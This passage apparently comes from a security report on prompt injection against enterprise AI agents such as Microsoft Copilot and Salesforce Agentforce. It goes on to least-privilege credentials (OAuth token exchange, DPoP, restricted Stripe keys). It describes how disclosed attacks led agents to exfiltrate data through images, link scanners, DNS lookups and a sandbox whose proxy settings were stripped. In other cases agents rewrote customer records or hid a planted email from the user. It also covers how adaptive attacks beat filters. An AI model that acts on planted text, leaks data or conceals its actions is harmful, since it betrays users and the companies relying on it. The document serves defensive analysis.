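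*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot couldn't send an email itself. A diagram based only on its write tools would have shown no route out, yet displaying an answer was enough to reach the outside world. The diagram should therefore include the outside world as a destination, with a route to it from anything that can trigger a network request.

The repair took several months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, according to Fortune (2025), and Aim Labs waited until June to publish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, according to Ravia. Aim sold protection against this kind of attack, but Microsoft's advisory and rating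 support the main points of Aim's account.

### What the repair left open

In December 2026, the same research group, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three began the same way, with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, and all three got past the classifier. They differed in how the data left, as Tamilselvan (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*, describes:

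- **Images.** The browser still restricted where images could come from, but a trusted Microsoft service made a separate outside request that the browser's policy didn't cover.
- **Saved files.** Copilot wrote the data into links in a document and saved it to the company's storage. Between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, something requested those links, probably an automatic link scanner.
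- **Code.** Copilot can run code on virtual machines that Microsoft describes as cut off from the network. Code there reached an outside server after it had removed the proxy settings meant to control its traffic.

The attack through saved files is a real example of an agent affecting another system through a stored record. Copilot's riskiest action was saving a document in the user's own storage. A different program, whose job was probably to protect users from bad links, then sent the data out. A diagram of only what the agent could do would not have shown this route.

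AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and that Cato knew of no affected customers.

Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that carries out longer tasks, could leak data in a similar hidden way. It could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that these messages could contain external images, so opening a message could send data to an attacker. That data could include download links for the user's stored files. The links worked without a login, so an attacker who obtained one could get the whole file.

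### Public forms: ShareLeak and PipeLeak

AI agents often read forms that companies invite strangers to fill in. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes two attacks that used such forms, which the security firm Capsule Security disclosed in April 2026. In ShareLeak, the attacker writes instructions in a field of a SharePoint form, and an agent built with Copilot Studio follows them and sends customer data out. In PipeLeak, the attacker fills in a public sales enquiry form, and the entry becomes a lead in the CRM system. When an agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce processes that lead, the text can make the agent export other leads in bulk.

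Microsoft had already fixed ShareLeak in January. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives its severity as 7.5, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that Microsoft nevertheless rated it critical and listed it as not exploited. The 7.5 is based only on the disclosure of data, with no damage to records. A base score doesn't account for what a particular customer has connected to the product, so a company whose agent could also order payments would face a larger risk than the score reflects.

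Salesforce and Capsule disagreed about what fix PipeLeak required. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had turned on human confirmation by default for agents' email actions. It also pointed to settings that let customers require human approval. Capsule objected that agents lose much of their autonomy if they have to wait for a person. Yet TechTarget lists manual oversight among Capsule's own recommendations, so the two companies may disagree less than they seem to. It remains unclear whether Salesforce fixed the general weakness or only Capsule's example of it.

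Claw Times also reported that Microsoft's patch for ShareLeak had failed to stop data from leaving. This claim goes further than the VentureBeat article it relied on, and Microsoft lists an official fix, so the report is weak evidence that the patch was bypassed.

Salesforce's forms provide a better documented example. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes ForcedLeak, a September 2025 attack that used the same kind of enquiry form as PipeLeak. Salesforce responded by enforcing Trusted URLs, a control that limits which outside addresses an agent's output may contain. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm Zenity got around this control a year later, again by putting text into the form. The attack, called SalesBleed, used the domain name system (DNS), which computers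 consult to find the server behind a web address. Looking up a name that contains stolen data delivers the data to whoever runs that domain's name server, even if no page loads. Salesforce closed this gap on 18 August 2026.

That makes three attacks through enquiry forms in about a year, each disclosed after the previous one was fixed, just as ReLeak followed EchoLeak. Blocking an address or a file type is a quick way to stop a known attack, but a company can't close its enquiry form or mailbox to strangers, and the model still reads what they write.

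### Copying records and changing them

Zenity had attacked both vendors' agents a year earlier. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes an attack on a replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. The agent read every email sent to a shared inbox, looked up customers in a database and forwarded requests to the right employee. The researchers first got it to reveal the names of its data sources. They then sent an email disguised as a correction to its instructions, and the agent emailed them Salesforce customer records.

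The replica held little data, with about ten rows in its main file, although Sharbat says one email could carry about 100 rows. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, paid an $8,000 reward and took two months to issue a fix. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter for injected prompts, and Sharbat expects other wording to get through. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an independent commentary, calls the findings sobering but warns that security firms often overstate such reports. Because Zenity attacked its own copy, the test shows that the design was vulnerable but doesn't establish that anyone could have stolen data from McKinsey.

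All the attacks so far combine access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment on Ravia's article. It is a good test for data theft, since removing any one of the three prevents it, but it doesn't cover an attacker who wants to change something.

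Zenity demonstrated this kind of attack on Einstein, Salesforce's earlier AI assistant. The attacker created support cases from outside. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that when a salesperson asked a routine question about the latest cases, Einstein read the planted ones and replaced all customers' email addresses with addresses at a domain the attacker controlled. Each new address contained the old one in coded form, so the attacker could tell who each intercepted message was meant for.

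This is the closest published match to the changed bank account in the manufacturer's case. Einstein had permission to edit contact details, and it sent nothing to the attacker during the session. Ordinary email software would have sent the attacker a message the next time the company wrote to a customer, so a control on outside links would not have helped.

Salesforce and Google dispute part of Zenity's account. Zenity said that the flaws marked "won't fix" included the Salesforce one and one in Google's Gemini that made the assistant show an attacker's bank account in place of a customer's. Salesforce told SecurityWeek (*Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*) that it had fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025, about a month before Zenity presented it, and Google said that new layered defences dealt with the problem. Zenity's account and the companies'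 could both be true if the companies first declined to fix the flaws and later changed their minds.

None of these demonstrations ran the whole chain from an email to a payment and a stored note. The Decoder mentions a chatbot that transferred $47,000 after a single prompt, but a contestant in a hacking competition typed that prompt directly. The nearest case for the stored note is CoSnitch, an attack on Copilot from August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the attack used malicious links to plant text in the assistant's persistent memory, and that Microsoft has patched the flaw. The manufacturer's worst case combines steps that researchers have mostly shown one at a time, in different products. That makes it plausible, but nobody has measured how often such a chain would succeed.

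### Have criminals done this?

The disclosures above come from researchers, most of whom work for firms that sell protection against such attacks. Microsoft reported no known theft through EchoLeak and listed ShareLeak as not exploited. However, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in an incident database, classes ShareLeak and PipeLeak as realised harm. Its AI-generated explanation says that the flaws "were exploited in practice", but it was the researchers who exploited them. Anyone who estimates the risk by counting incidents in such a database will count laboratory tests as thefts.

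In 2025, Google told SecurityWeek that attackers rarely used prompt injection outside research. That may be changing, because Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use prompt injection against AI agents. This is evidence of intent and effort, which is weaker than evidence of a successful theft.

In the best-known criminal cases, attackers run their own agents. Salesforce describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack named by the security firm Sysdig and reported in July 2026. A person started it, and an AI agent then carried out the technical work of the break-in. Chen and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that reportedly used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to spy on roughly thirty targets. Such attacks make break-ins cheaper, but they don't require the victim to have an agent,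 so they are weak evidence of how often outsiders hijack an agent that a company has connected to its own accounts.

The lack of known victims is less reassuring for data theft, because theft through an agent can be hard to see. ShadowLeak, a test on ChatGPT's research agent, succeeded in every repeated trial. The request carrying the stolen data came from the provider's servers, so it might not have shown up in the victim's browser or the company's monitoring. The email used in EchoLeak included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email. A company could lose records this way and never find out, although a provider such as Microsoft, which runs the service, is better placed to look for signs of theft.

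A diverted payment is harder to hide, because the real supplier eventually asks for its money. The absence of reported cases is therefore somewhat better evidence for payments than for data. But the accounting records would show only a changed bank account followed by a transfer. Fraudsters have long achieved the same result by writing to accounts departments while posing as suppliers, so an investigator who found those two entries might never ask what the agent had read.

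## Can a better model or a filter stop the attack?

Every step in the attack on the manufacturer depends on a model acting on a stranger's text, so the most direct remedy is a model that won't act on it. AI laboratories train their models to ignore instructions that arrive in data. Many products also run filters that look for such instructions, or for suspicious actions that result from them. Neither defence changes what the agent is authorised to do. If both fail, the manufacturer's agent can still pay out €500,000 in a day and share 40,000 files, so the manufacturer's risk depends heavily on how often they fail.

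### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

This training needs a large supply of attacks, which laboratories now generate automatically. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its version "model hardening". An automated attacker writes injections designed to extract sensitive information, and the developers place them in realistic tasks. They train Gemini to carry out the user's original request and ignore the planted text. OpenAI trains its models against a similar automated attacker called GPT-Red.

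Training makes a model less likely to follow planted text, but it doesn't create the division between commands and data that a database engine has, so developers have to measure how well the training worked. In one DeepMind test, a program wrote injections for an email task, discarded those that failed and kept refining the promising ones. According to SecurityWeek, this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which had received the new training.

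### Filters before and after the model

A filter is usually a classifier, a program that labels text or actions as harmless or suspicious. An input filter checks an email or a tool's result before the agent's model acts on it. An output filter checks the model's reply or tool call before the surrounding software carries it out. Anthropic uses both kinds in its coding product, where "probes" inspect tool results and another classifier can block dangerous tool calls. In addition to training Gemini, Google uses classifiers, removes suspicious links and asks users for confirmation.

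Bunq's filter missed an injection that resembled ordinary transaction data. A stricter filter would also stop genuine invoices, because they contain instructions such as which reference to quote and when to pay. A filter that blocked every instruction would block most of the manufacturer's post. Even one that wrongly stopped only 2% of the 500 monthly invoices would leave staff with ten to check by hand each month.

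### How researchers count a successful attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a test environment that many later studies have used. Its banking section has 11 tools, 16 ordinary tasks and 9 attacker goals, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the attacker's text is in something the agent reads while doing the task.

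*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code checks the simulated accounts after each run to see whether the attacker's transfer went through, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own report or another model's opinion of it. Researchers also need to know how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, because an agent that did nothing would never make the attacker's transfer. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a filter placed in front of each tool call, measures both attack success and task completion.

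A newer benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026), has less predictable tasks, in which the agent must change its plan as it learns more. The tasks involve seven kinds of application, including banking. Some of the outside text contains helpful instructions, so a filter can't score well by blocking every instruction in it. *AutoDojo* (2026) counts 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases in AgentDyn.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

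The AgentDojo paper warns against relying on a fixed list of attacks to test defences, because it is very easy to build a defence against any particular attack. A real attacker who fails can try something else. Researchers imitate this with adaptive attacks, which they revise after seeing how the defended system responds.

Published defences have done badly in these tests. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study, got past 12 defences using automated search, trial-and-error learning and attacks devised by people. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its safety rules. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that another study bypassed all eight injection defences it tried.

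One of the defeated defences, StruQ, trains a model to follow instructions only in a marked part of its input. The attacking program learned to write text that looked like system-level instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that StruQ and a related method, MetaSecAlign, offer essentially no protection against an attacker who adapts. It attributes such failures to training on a fixed or weak set of attacks. Earlier research on image recognition showed that training works better when the attacks keep improving as it proceeds, although it protects only against the kinds of attack used.

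There is some reason for optimism about the large laboratories, because their automated attackers are closer to this better method. The 2025 results are strong evidence against trusting a defence that has been tested only against known attacks, but they don't measure how well a 2026 model resists attack.

### Figures from the 2026 system cards

A system card is the safety report that a laboratory publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and gives results for several kinds of attack:

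| Test of Fable 5.1 | Does the attacker adapt? | Attempts allowed | Success without injection filters | Success with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | No | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | Not tested |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | No; the attacks come from tests on an older model | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | None |
| Operating a computer screen, 14 scenarios | Yes, to the scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 scenarios |
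| Coding, 40 scenarios, stronger attacker | Yes, to the scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 scenarios |

The security firm Gray Swan built its benchmark from 1,804 attacks that people had submitted to public competitions and that worked against several models. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. The manufacturer's agent mostly calls tools, and in tool-calling scenarios the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% even after 15 attempts. This is the most encouraging figure for the manufacturer, but it comes from fixed attacks.

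The coding result is much worse. Anthropic also runs a classifier that looks for requests related to cyberattacks and can hand them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It diverted about 64% of the requests in this test, and every successful attack came through the older model, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted requests, which may have been more dangerous. But customers get both models and the classifier together, and in this test a filter against one kind of misuse made another kind easier.

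Filters also add less protection to some models than to others. With the stronger coding attacker, Anthropic's probes stopped about 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Claude Opus 5, but only 19% of those against Claude Sonnet 5, which had resisted best without the probes. Attacks that fool a resistant model may also look the least like attacks. A company therefore can't multiply the failure rates of its model and its filter to get a combined rate.

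OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports that indirect injections from its automated attacker succeeded 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the 3.77% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol and cautions that such rates are not the probability of a real breach. OpenAI's figure is an average over single queries. For some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI instead counts a success only if the model withstands all *n* attempts, which would be a more useful measure for an agent that can make payments.

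Even one model's score on the same benchmark can change quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in August that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The larger set of attacks probably explains most of the difference.

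### From one attempt to a thousand

Suppose a malicious email has a 0.1% chance of success, the figure for one attempt on Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's benchmark, and an attacker sends 1,000 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

`1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%`

An attacker could send that many emails in a year at fewer than three a day, for almost no money.

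Real attempts are not independent, because attacks succeed much more often on some tasks and with some wordings than others. An attacker who repeats an email that has failed will probably fail again. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier, weaker version of the coding attacker beat Fable 5.1 with its filters in 2.05% of attempts. If each attempt had been an independent 2.05% chance, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken into about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke into only 18. The pattern is the same for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against it succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer screen, and that the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If those attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded.

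But the same dependence helps an attacker who has found wording that works, because that wording will probably work again, including against other companies that use the same model in a similar way. An attacker can also improve the odds with each attempt by learning from failures, as Louck and colleagues did with their merchant text. So 63% is probably too high for someone who keeps sending the same poor email, but it could be far too low for someone who tests and revises.

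Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who trains on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated failures may expose them. This is a fair objection to reading 56.87% as a forecast. However, an attacker can often practise on a similar agent built with the same commercial model, and failed attempts expose the attacker only if the company records and reviews them. A filter's alerts may be worth keeping just to provide that record. They should go to the company's staff, not the sender, because the adaptive tests in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* let attackers use a defence's explanations to refine their next attempt.

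### False statements

The false stock claims that steered AP2's shopping agents contained no instruction that the model could have refused, and a false invoice can work the same way. If an invoice looks genuine but lists a thief's account number, an agent that pays it is doing what the clerk asked.

Anthropic measures how often a model will "follow an injected instruction", so its success rates may be a poor guide to this kind of fraud. Yet agents often need outside text to settle part of a task. *AutoDojo* sorts AgentDyn's 60 user tasks by how much the user has specified. The user leaves the action itself open in 12 tasks and a detail of the action open in another 30, and only 18 are fully specified. AgentDojo's unpaid bill has an open detail, because the user names the file but the amount and payee come from the file.

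A better model might still help by noticing that the account number on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier record, and asking a member of staff. It couldn't safely reject every new account number, because real suppliers change banks. The comparison also fails if the agent has already changed the supplier record.

### What a payment or a data leak demands

These defences are still worth using. A company benefits from training just by choosing a more resistant model, and it can add a filter without redesigning its agent. Both defences are improving, and they stop most crude attacks, which are probably the most common kind. They also help where no exact rule is available, for example when an agent has to summarise a long document from outside the company.

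Average attack success rates are a poor guide to the remaining risk, though, because they give every successful attack the same weight. A test might count a misdirected payment and a false calendar entry as one success each. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a more relevant test for data leaks, which measures whether an injection can extract sensitive information from many conversations that the attacker has never seen. Even one such success could release all 40,000 of the manufacturer's files, and improving the model later would not undo the leak.

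For payments, the size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If each malicious email had a 0.1% chance of costing the manufacturer its full daily limit of €500,000, the average loss would be €500 per email. A model ten times as resistant would reduce that to €50, but a successful email would still cost €500,000. Lowering the daily limit to €50,000 instead would also reduce the average to €50, and would cap any day's loss at €50,000.

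## How narrow can an agent's credentials be made?

A daily payment limit restricts only one of the things an agent's credentials allow. A credential is whatever a program presents to show what it may do, such as a password, key or token.

| Restriction | What the manufacturer's agent has now | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Standing logins that it uses for everyone's tasks | Its own identity, linked to the clerk it is working for |
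| Operation | Read, write, send, share and pay | Read, record invoices and pay |
| Record | Every supplier and all 40,000 files | The current supplier |
| Amount | €500,000 a day in total | €5,000 a day for each supplier |
| Payee | Any account it enters in a supplier record | Accounts that staff have registered |
| Time | Until someone cancels the login | Minutes |
| Number of uses | Unlimited | One payment for each invoice |

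A gap in one row can undo a limit in another. For example, the €5,000 cap on each payment achieved little because the number of payments was unlimited. Identity comes first because the other limits attach to it. If several agents share a service account, an administrator can't cut off one of them without stopping the rest.

### The user's rights and the task's needs

An agent that works for a clerk should hold only the rights that the clerk has and the task needs:

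`agent's rights = user's rights ∩ task's needs`

Suppose a clerk can open every supplier's folder and record any invoice, but can't change bank details. The clerk asks an agent to record one invoice from a valve supplier. The overlap between the clerk's rights and what the task needs is access to that supplier's order and folder, and permission to record an invoice. If the agent had all the clerk's rights, it could also open every other supplier's folder. If its rights depended only on the task, the clerk could use it as a confused deputy, for example by giving it a task that requires changing bank details.

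In AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, an administrator gives a role a set of permissions, and a program that takes on the role can attach a second, narrower policy for one session. AWS automatically limits the session to the permissions that appear in both.

Somebody still has to list the rights the task needs. The model shouldn't do this after reading the email, because the email could influence the list. Ordinary code can write the list for the manufacturer, since one invoice needs much the same rights as the next. The list is much harder to write for a request such as "sort out my inbox", where the overlap may end up close to everything the user can do.

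### Exchanging one token for a narrower one

OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for giving software limited access to an account without giving it the password. An authorisation server issues a token, and the system that holds the data accepts the token in place of a login. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program can trade one token for another. For the clerk's invoice, the exchange would work like this:

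1. The agent's software sends the authorisation server a token that represents the clerk and another that represents the agent. It names the system it wants to use and the scope it wants, which is a short label such as "record-invoices".
2. The server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for this clerk. The clerk's token can itself name the programs that may do so.
3. The server issues a new token for the ERP system. It identifies the clerk as the subject and the agent as the actor, and it has its own scope and expiry time.
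4. The ERP system checks the token before it records the invoice, and can log both identities.

The agent's own token is optional in this standard. Without it, the exchange produces impersonation, in which the ERP system can't tell the agent from the clerk. Including it makes delegation possible, but whether the new token identifies both the agent and the clerk depends on the server's policy.

In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds. Short lifetimes matter because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the manufacturer cancels the clerk's token, the agent's token may keep working until it expires.

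A single token request that covers several systems can also produce a wider token than intended. If the agent's software requests "read" and "write" for both the ERP system and the storage service, the request covers all four combinations, including permission to write to storage. Requesting a separate token for each system avoids this.

When one agent passes work to another, the new token can list the earlier agents in the chain. But under the standard by Jones and colleagues, the receiving system must not use that list to decide on access. It may consider only the user, the current agent and the token's own limits. A payment service that followed the standard could therefore record that a request had passed through an agent that reads strangers' emails, but couldn't refuse the payment for that reason. To do that, it would need some other mark of where the instruction came from.

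Companies also lack a common way to describe agents in these tokens. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard from April, that existing specifications define no consistent form for delegated relationships and no way to classify the actor. A rule such as "no AI agent may change bank details" is hard to enforce if the token doesn't show that the actor is an AI agent.

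### Writing the payment into the permission

A scope label suits a permission such as reading a profile, but it can't easily express "pay this supplier €123.50". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a structured description to the request. This is a shortened version of their payment example:

```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
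  "creditorName": "Merchant A",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02100100109307118603"},
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "123.50"}
}
```

The authorisation server shows the user the details of the program's request. If the user agrees, the server issues a token tied to those details and makes them available to the payment service, which must refuse anything else. The server must also reject a request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise, so a misspelt limit causes an error instead of being ignored.

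The same method works for files. Another example lets a program read one folder and both read and write a single file inside it. A program can also start with a broad approval and later ask for a token that covers only part of it, such as listing accounts without seeing balances. But the standard has no general way to decide whether one permission is narrower than another. In some systems "write" includes "read" and in others it doesn't, so whoever designs each type of permission has to define the comparison.

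The payment example has no field for the number of uses. The token in the sample response expires after an hour, but the payment service still has to determine whether a second payment of €123.50 within that hour is a repeat or a new order.

The larger weakness is that the model may fill in the account number. If it copies the number from a false invoice, the token will authorise a payment to the thief, however narrow its scope. AP2's mandates have the same problem when a shopping agent drafts its own limits. The manufacturer should have ordinary code take the account number from the supplier record, which the agent must not be able to edit.

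### Tying a token to its holder

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Agents make this riskier because tool results and logs can accidentally contain tokens, and injected text may lead the model to send them out. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a way to make a copied token useless on its own.

The agent's software creates a key pair and keeps the private key. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof with the private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key. The software then signs a new proof for every request it makes with the token. Each proof covers the address being called, the request type, the time and a hash of the token. The receiving system compares all of this with the request and the key tied to the token, and refuses the request if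 anything differs.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign the next proof. But an attacker who misleads the model doesn't need to steal anything, because the agent's own software will sign a proof for the harmful request. Fett and colleagues discuss a close parallel in web browsers, where malicious code running inside a legitimate application can use the application's key. They think there is probably no feasible defence at this level except keeping such code out, and they leave the problem outside the standard.

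The proof also doesn't cover the request body, which in a payment order normally contains the payee and the amount. DPoP therefore protects the token, but another mechanism has to limit the payment.

### Restricted keys and single-use payments

The payment company Stripe offers several products that limit what an agent can do with money. A program with an ordinary secret key can do anything in a business's Stripe account, including issuing refunds and triggering payouts. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, a restricted key starts with no permissions, and the business chooses None, Read or Write for each type of record. Stripe recommends these keys for AI agents, with a separate key for each service that connects to Stripe.

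These settings restrict the operation and the type of record, but they have no field for an amount or a payee, so a key that can write payouts is powerful even if it can do little else. Stripe's *API keys* describes two further safeguards. A company can limit a key to the network addresses of its own servers, and it can tag a key as belonging to an autonomous agent. Tagged keys are subject to approval rules, which by default cover payouts, refunds and changes to the account's settings.

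For a single purchase, a company can use a token that works only for that purchase. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, which covers purchases made through ChatGPT, OpenAI sends the shopper's card details and a set of limits to the merchant's payment company, which returns a token that works only within those limits. Stripe's version, the shared payment token, never reveals the card number to the seller, and the agent can revoke it at any time, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*. The sample token in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* allows $10 within 24 hours.

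Stripe also issues payment cards that agents can use at shops with no special arrangements for AI. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* recommends a separate virtual card for each agent, and *Issuing lifecycle controls* describes how to cancel a card automatically after a set number of payments.

| Limit | OpenAI's delegated token | Stripe's shared token | Stripe's card for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Required maximum | Required maximum | Optional limit per payment or per period |
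| Payee | One merchant and one checkout | One seller | Chosen categories of merchant |
| Time | Required expiry | Optional expiry | Until the company cancels the card |
| Uses | One | Any, up to the maximum | One or more, if the company sets a number |

A card limit is not exact, because a merchant first requests authorisation for an expected amount and can later settle the charge for a different one. In Stripe's example, a merchant authorises $75 and then takes $92. The company can dispute the extra $17 if it notices the difference.

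A company can also run its own check on every card payment. Stripe sends the company's server the merchant's name, the amount and any notes the company attached to the card, such as the order number and the intended merchant. The server has two seconds to approve or decline the payment. If it doesn't answer in time, Stripe applies the card's default rules, so those rules need to be strict enough to protect the company without the check.

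These tokens and cards suit purchases from shops, but the manufacturer pays most of its suppliers by bank transfer. The equivalent control for transfers is a list of registered accounts that the payment service or the bank enforces.

### One folder for fifteen minutes

Cloud storage services can issue short-lived credentials that cover a single folder. AWS's *S3 Access Grants concepts* explains that when a program requests access to a storage location, the service looks for a grant that staff have already made to that program and returns a temporary credential limited to the storage area, folder or file in the grant. The credential lasts an hour by default, but the program can request a period between 15 minutes and 12 hours. AWS's *S3Control / Client / get_data_access* adds that the program can request read access, write access or both.

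If staff give the agent's software a grant for all supplier folders and it requests only the valve supplier's folder, the credential it receives will cover the whole grant by default, according to AWS. To get a credential for only that folder, the software has to request "Minimal" privilege. The grant would still let it request any other supplier's folder, so ordinary code should make the request without input from the model.

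A 15-minute limit prevents later use of a credential, for example by someone who finds it in last week's log, but it doesn't stop an attack in progress, because a program can copy a folder in seconds. Fifteen minutes can also be too long. If the agent handled one invoice a minute and kept every credential until it expired, it would have access to 15 suppliers' folders at once. The manufacturer's software should discard the credential when each invoice is finished and start the next invoice in a new session.

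### The manufacturer's agent with narrower rights

The manufacturer can now cut its agent's rights in all four systems:

| System | What the agent can still read | What the agent can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Every message | Nothing; it can no longer send mail |
| ERP system | Orders and accounts | Invoices, but not supplier master records |
| Payment service | Transactions | Payments to registered accounts, up to €5,000 per supplier per day without a person |
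| Cloud storage | The current supplier's folder | Nothing |

Outsiders can still get text into all four systems, but the agent can now write to only two, the ERP system and the payment service. For each of these, text from any of the other three systems can lead to a change, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 routes, down from 12. If the manufacturer also withheld the reference lines and sender names on incoming payments, the route from the payment service to the ERP system would close and five would remain.

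Most steps of the worst-case attack from the email now fail. The agent can't replace the supplier's bank account, so a payment goes to the real supplier. It can't email the files to anyone or save a note in storage. It can still put text in the notes field of an invoice, which a later session may read.

An attacker who controls no registered supplier can no longer take any money through the agent, although the agent might still pay genuine suppliers the wrong amounts and leave the manufacturer to recover the overpayments. An attacker who controls one registered supplier can take €5,000 in a day, down from €500,000. The number of routes has only halved while the possible daily loss has fallen by 99%, so the number of routes is a poor measure of a change's value.

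The limit applies per supplier per day. One dishonest supplier could take €100,000 over 20 working days if nobody noticed, and 100 sham suppliers could together take €500,000 in a single day. The manufacturer should therefore keep an overall daily limit too. Its security now also depends heavily on how carefully its staff register suppliers. Those staff may receive forged requests to change a supplier's bank account, which the agent's credentials can't prevent.

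This reduces the exposed files from 40,000 to those in one folder. An attacker may be able to choose the folder by forging a supplier's address, but would then have difficulty getting the contents out. A registered supplier could still receive data through the reference line on outgoing payments. A limit of €5,000 would allow 500,000 payments of one cent, each with its own message. The agent can still read other suppliers' prices in the ERP system, which a competitor might want. The manufacturer could prevent leaks through the reference line by allowing only one payment per invoice and having ordinary code fill in the purchase order number there.

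### Harmless permissions that combine

The narrower agent can still both record an invoice and pay it, which is one of its original conflicts. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) bases a general objection to least privilege on such combinations. An administrator who reviews permissions one at a time may approve each of them and miss what they allow together, especially when they belong to different agents. For example, an agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve another agent's access to it.

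Parisel proposes a further rule, least autonomy, which limits what an agent can bring about through other agents as well as what it can do directly. Applying it starts with a tree of the company's departments and systems. The distance between two actions depends on how far up the tree one has to go to find a unit that contains both:

`distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)`

D is the depth of that shared unit, with the whole company at depth 0, and the sensitivity factor runs from 1 to 2. In Parisel's example, two sensitive actions are 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.219 apart if one is in finance and the other in engineering, and 1.75 × 1/32 ≈ 0.055 apart if they are in different parts of finance.

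The administrator then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The arrow stays in the diagram only if the permissions involved are at least a chosen distance apart. An agent's effective autonomy includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. The system passes if it meets three conditions:

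- No agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance.
- Someone has explicitly authorised every arrow.
- No agent can influence another in a way that defeats an approval or joins parts of the company that should stay separate.

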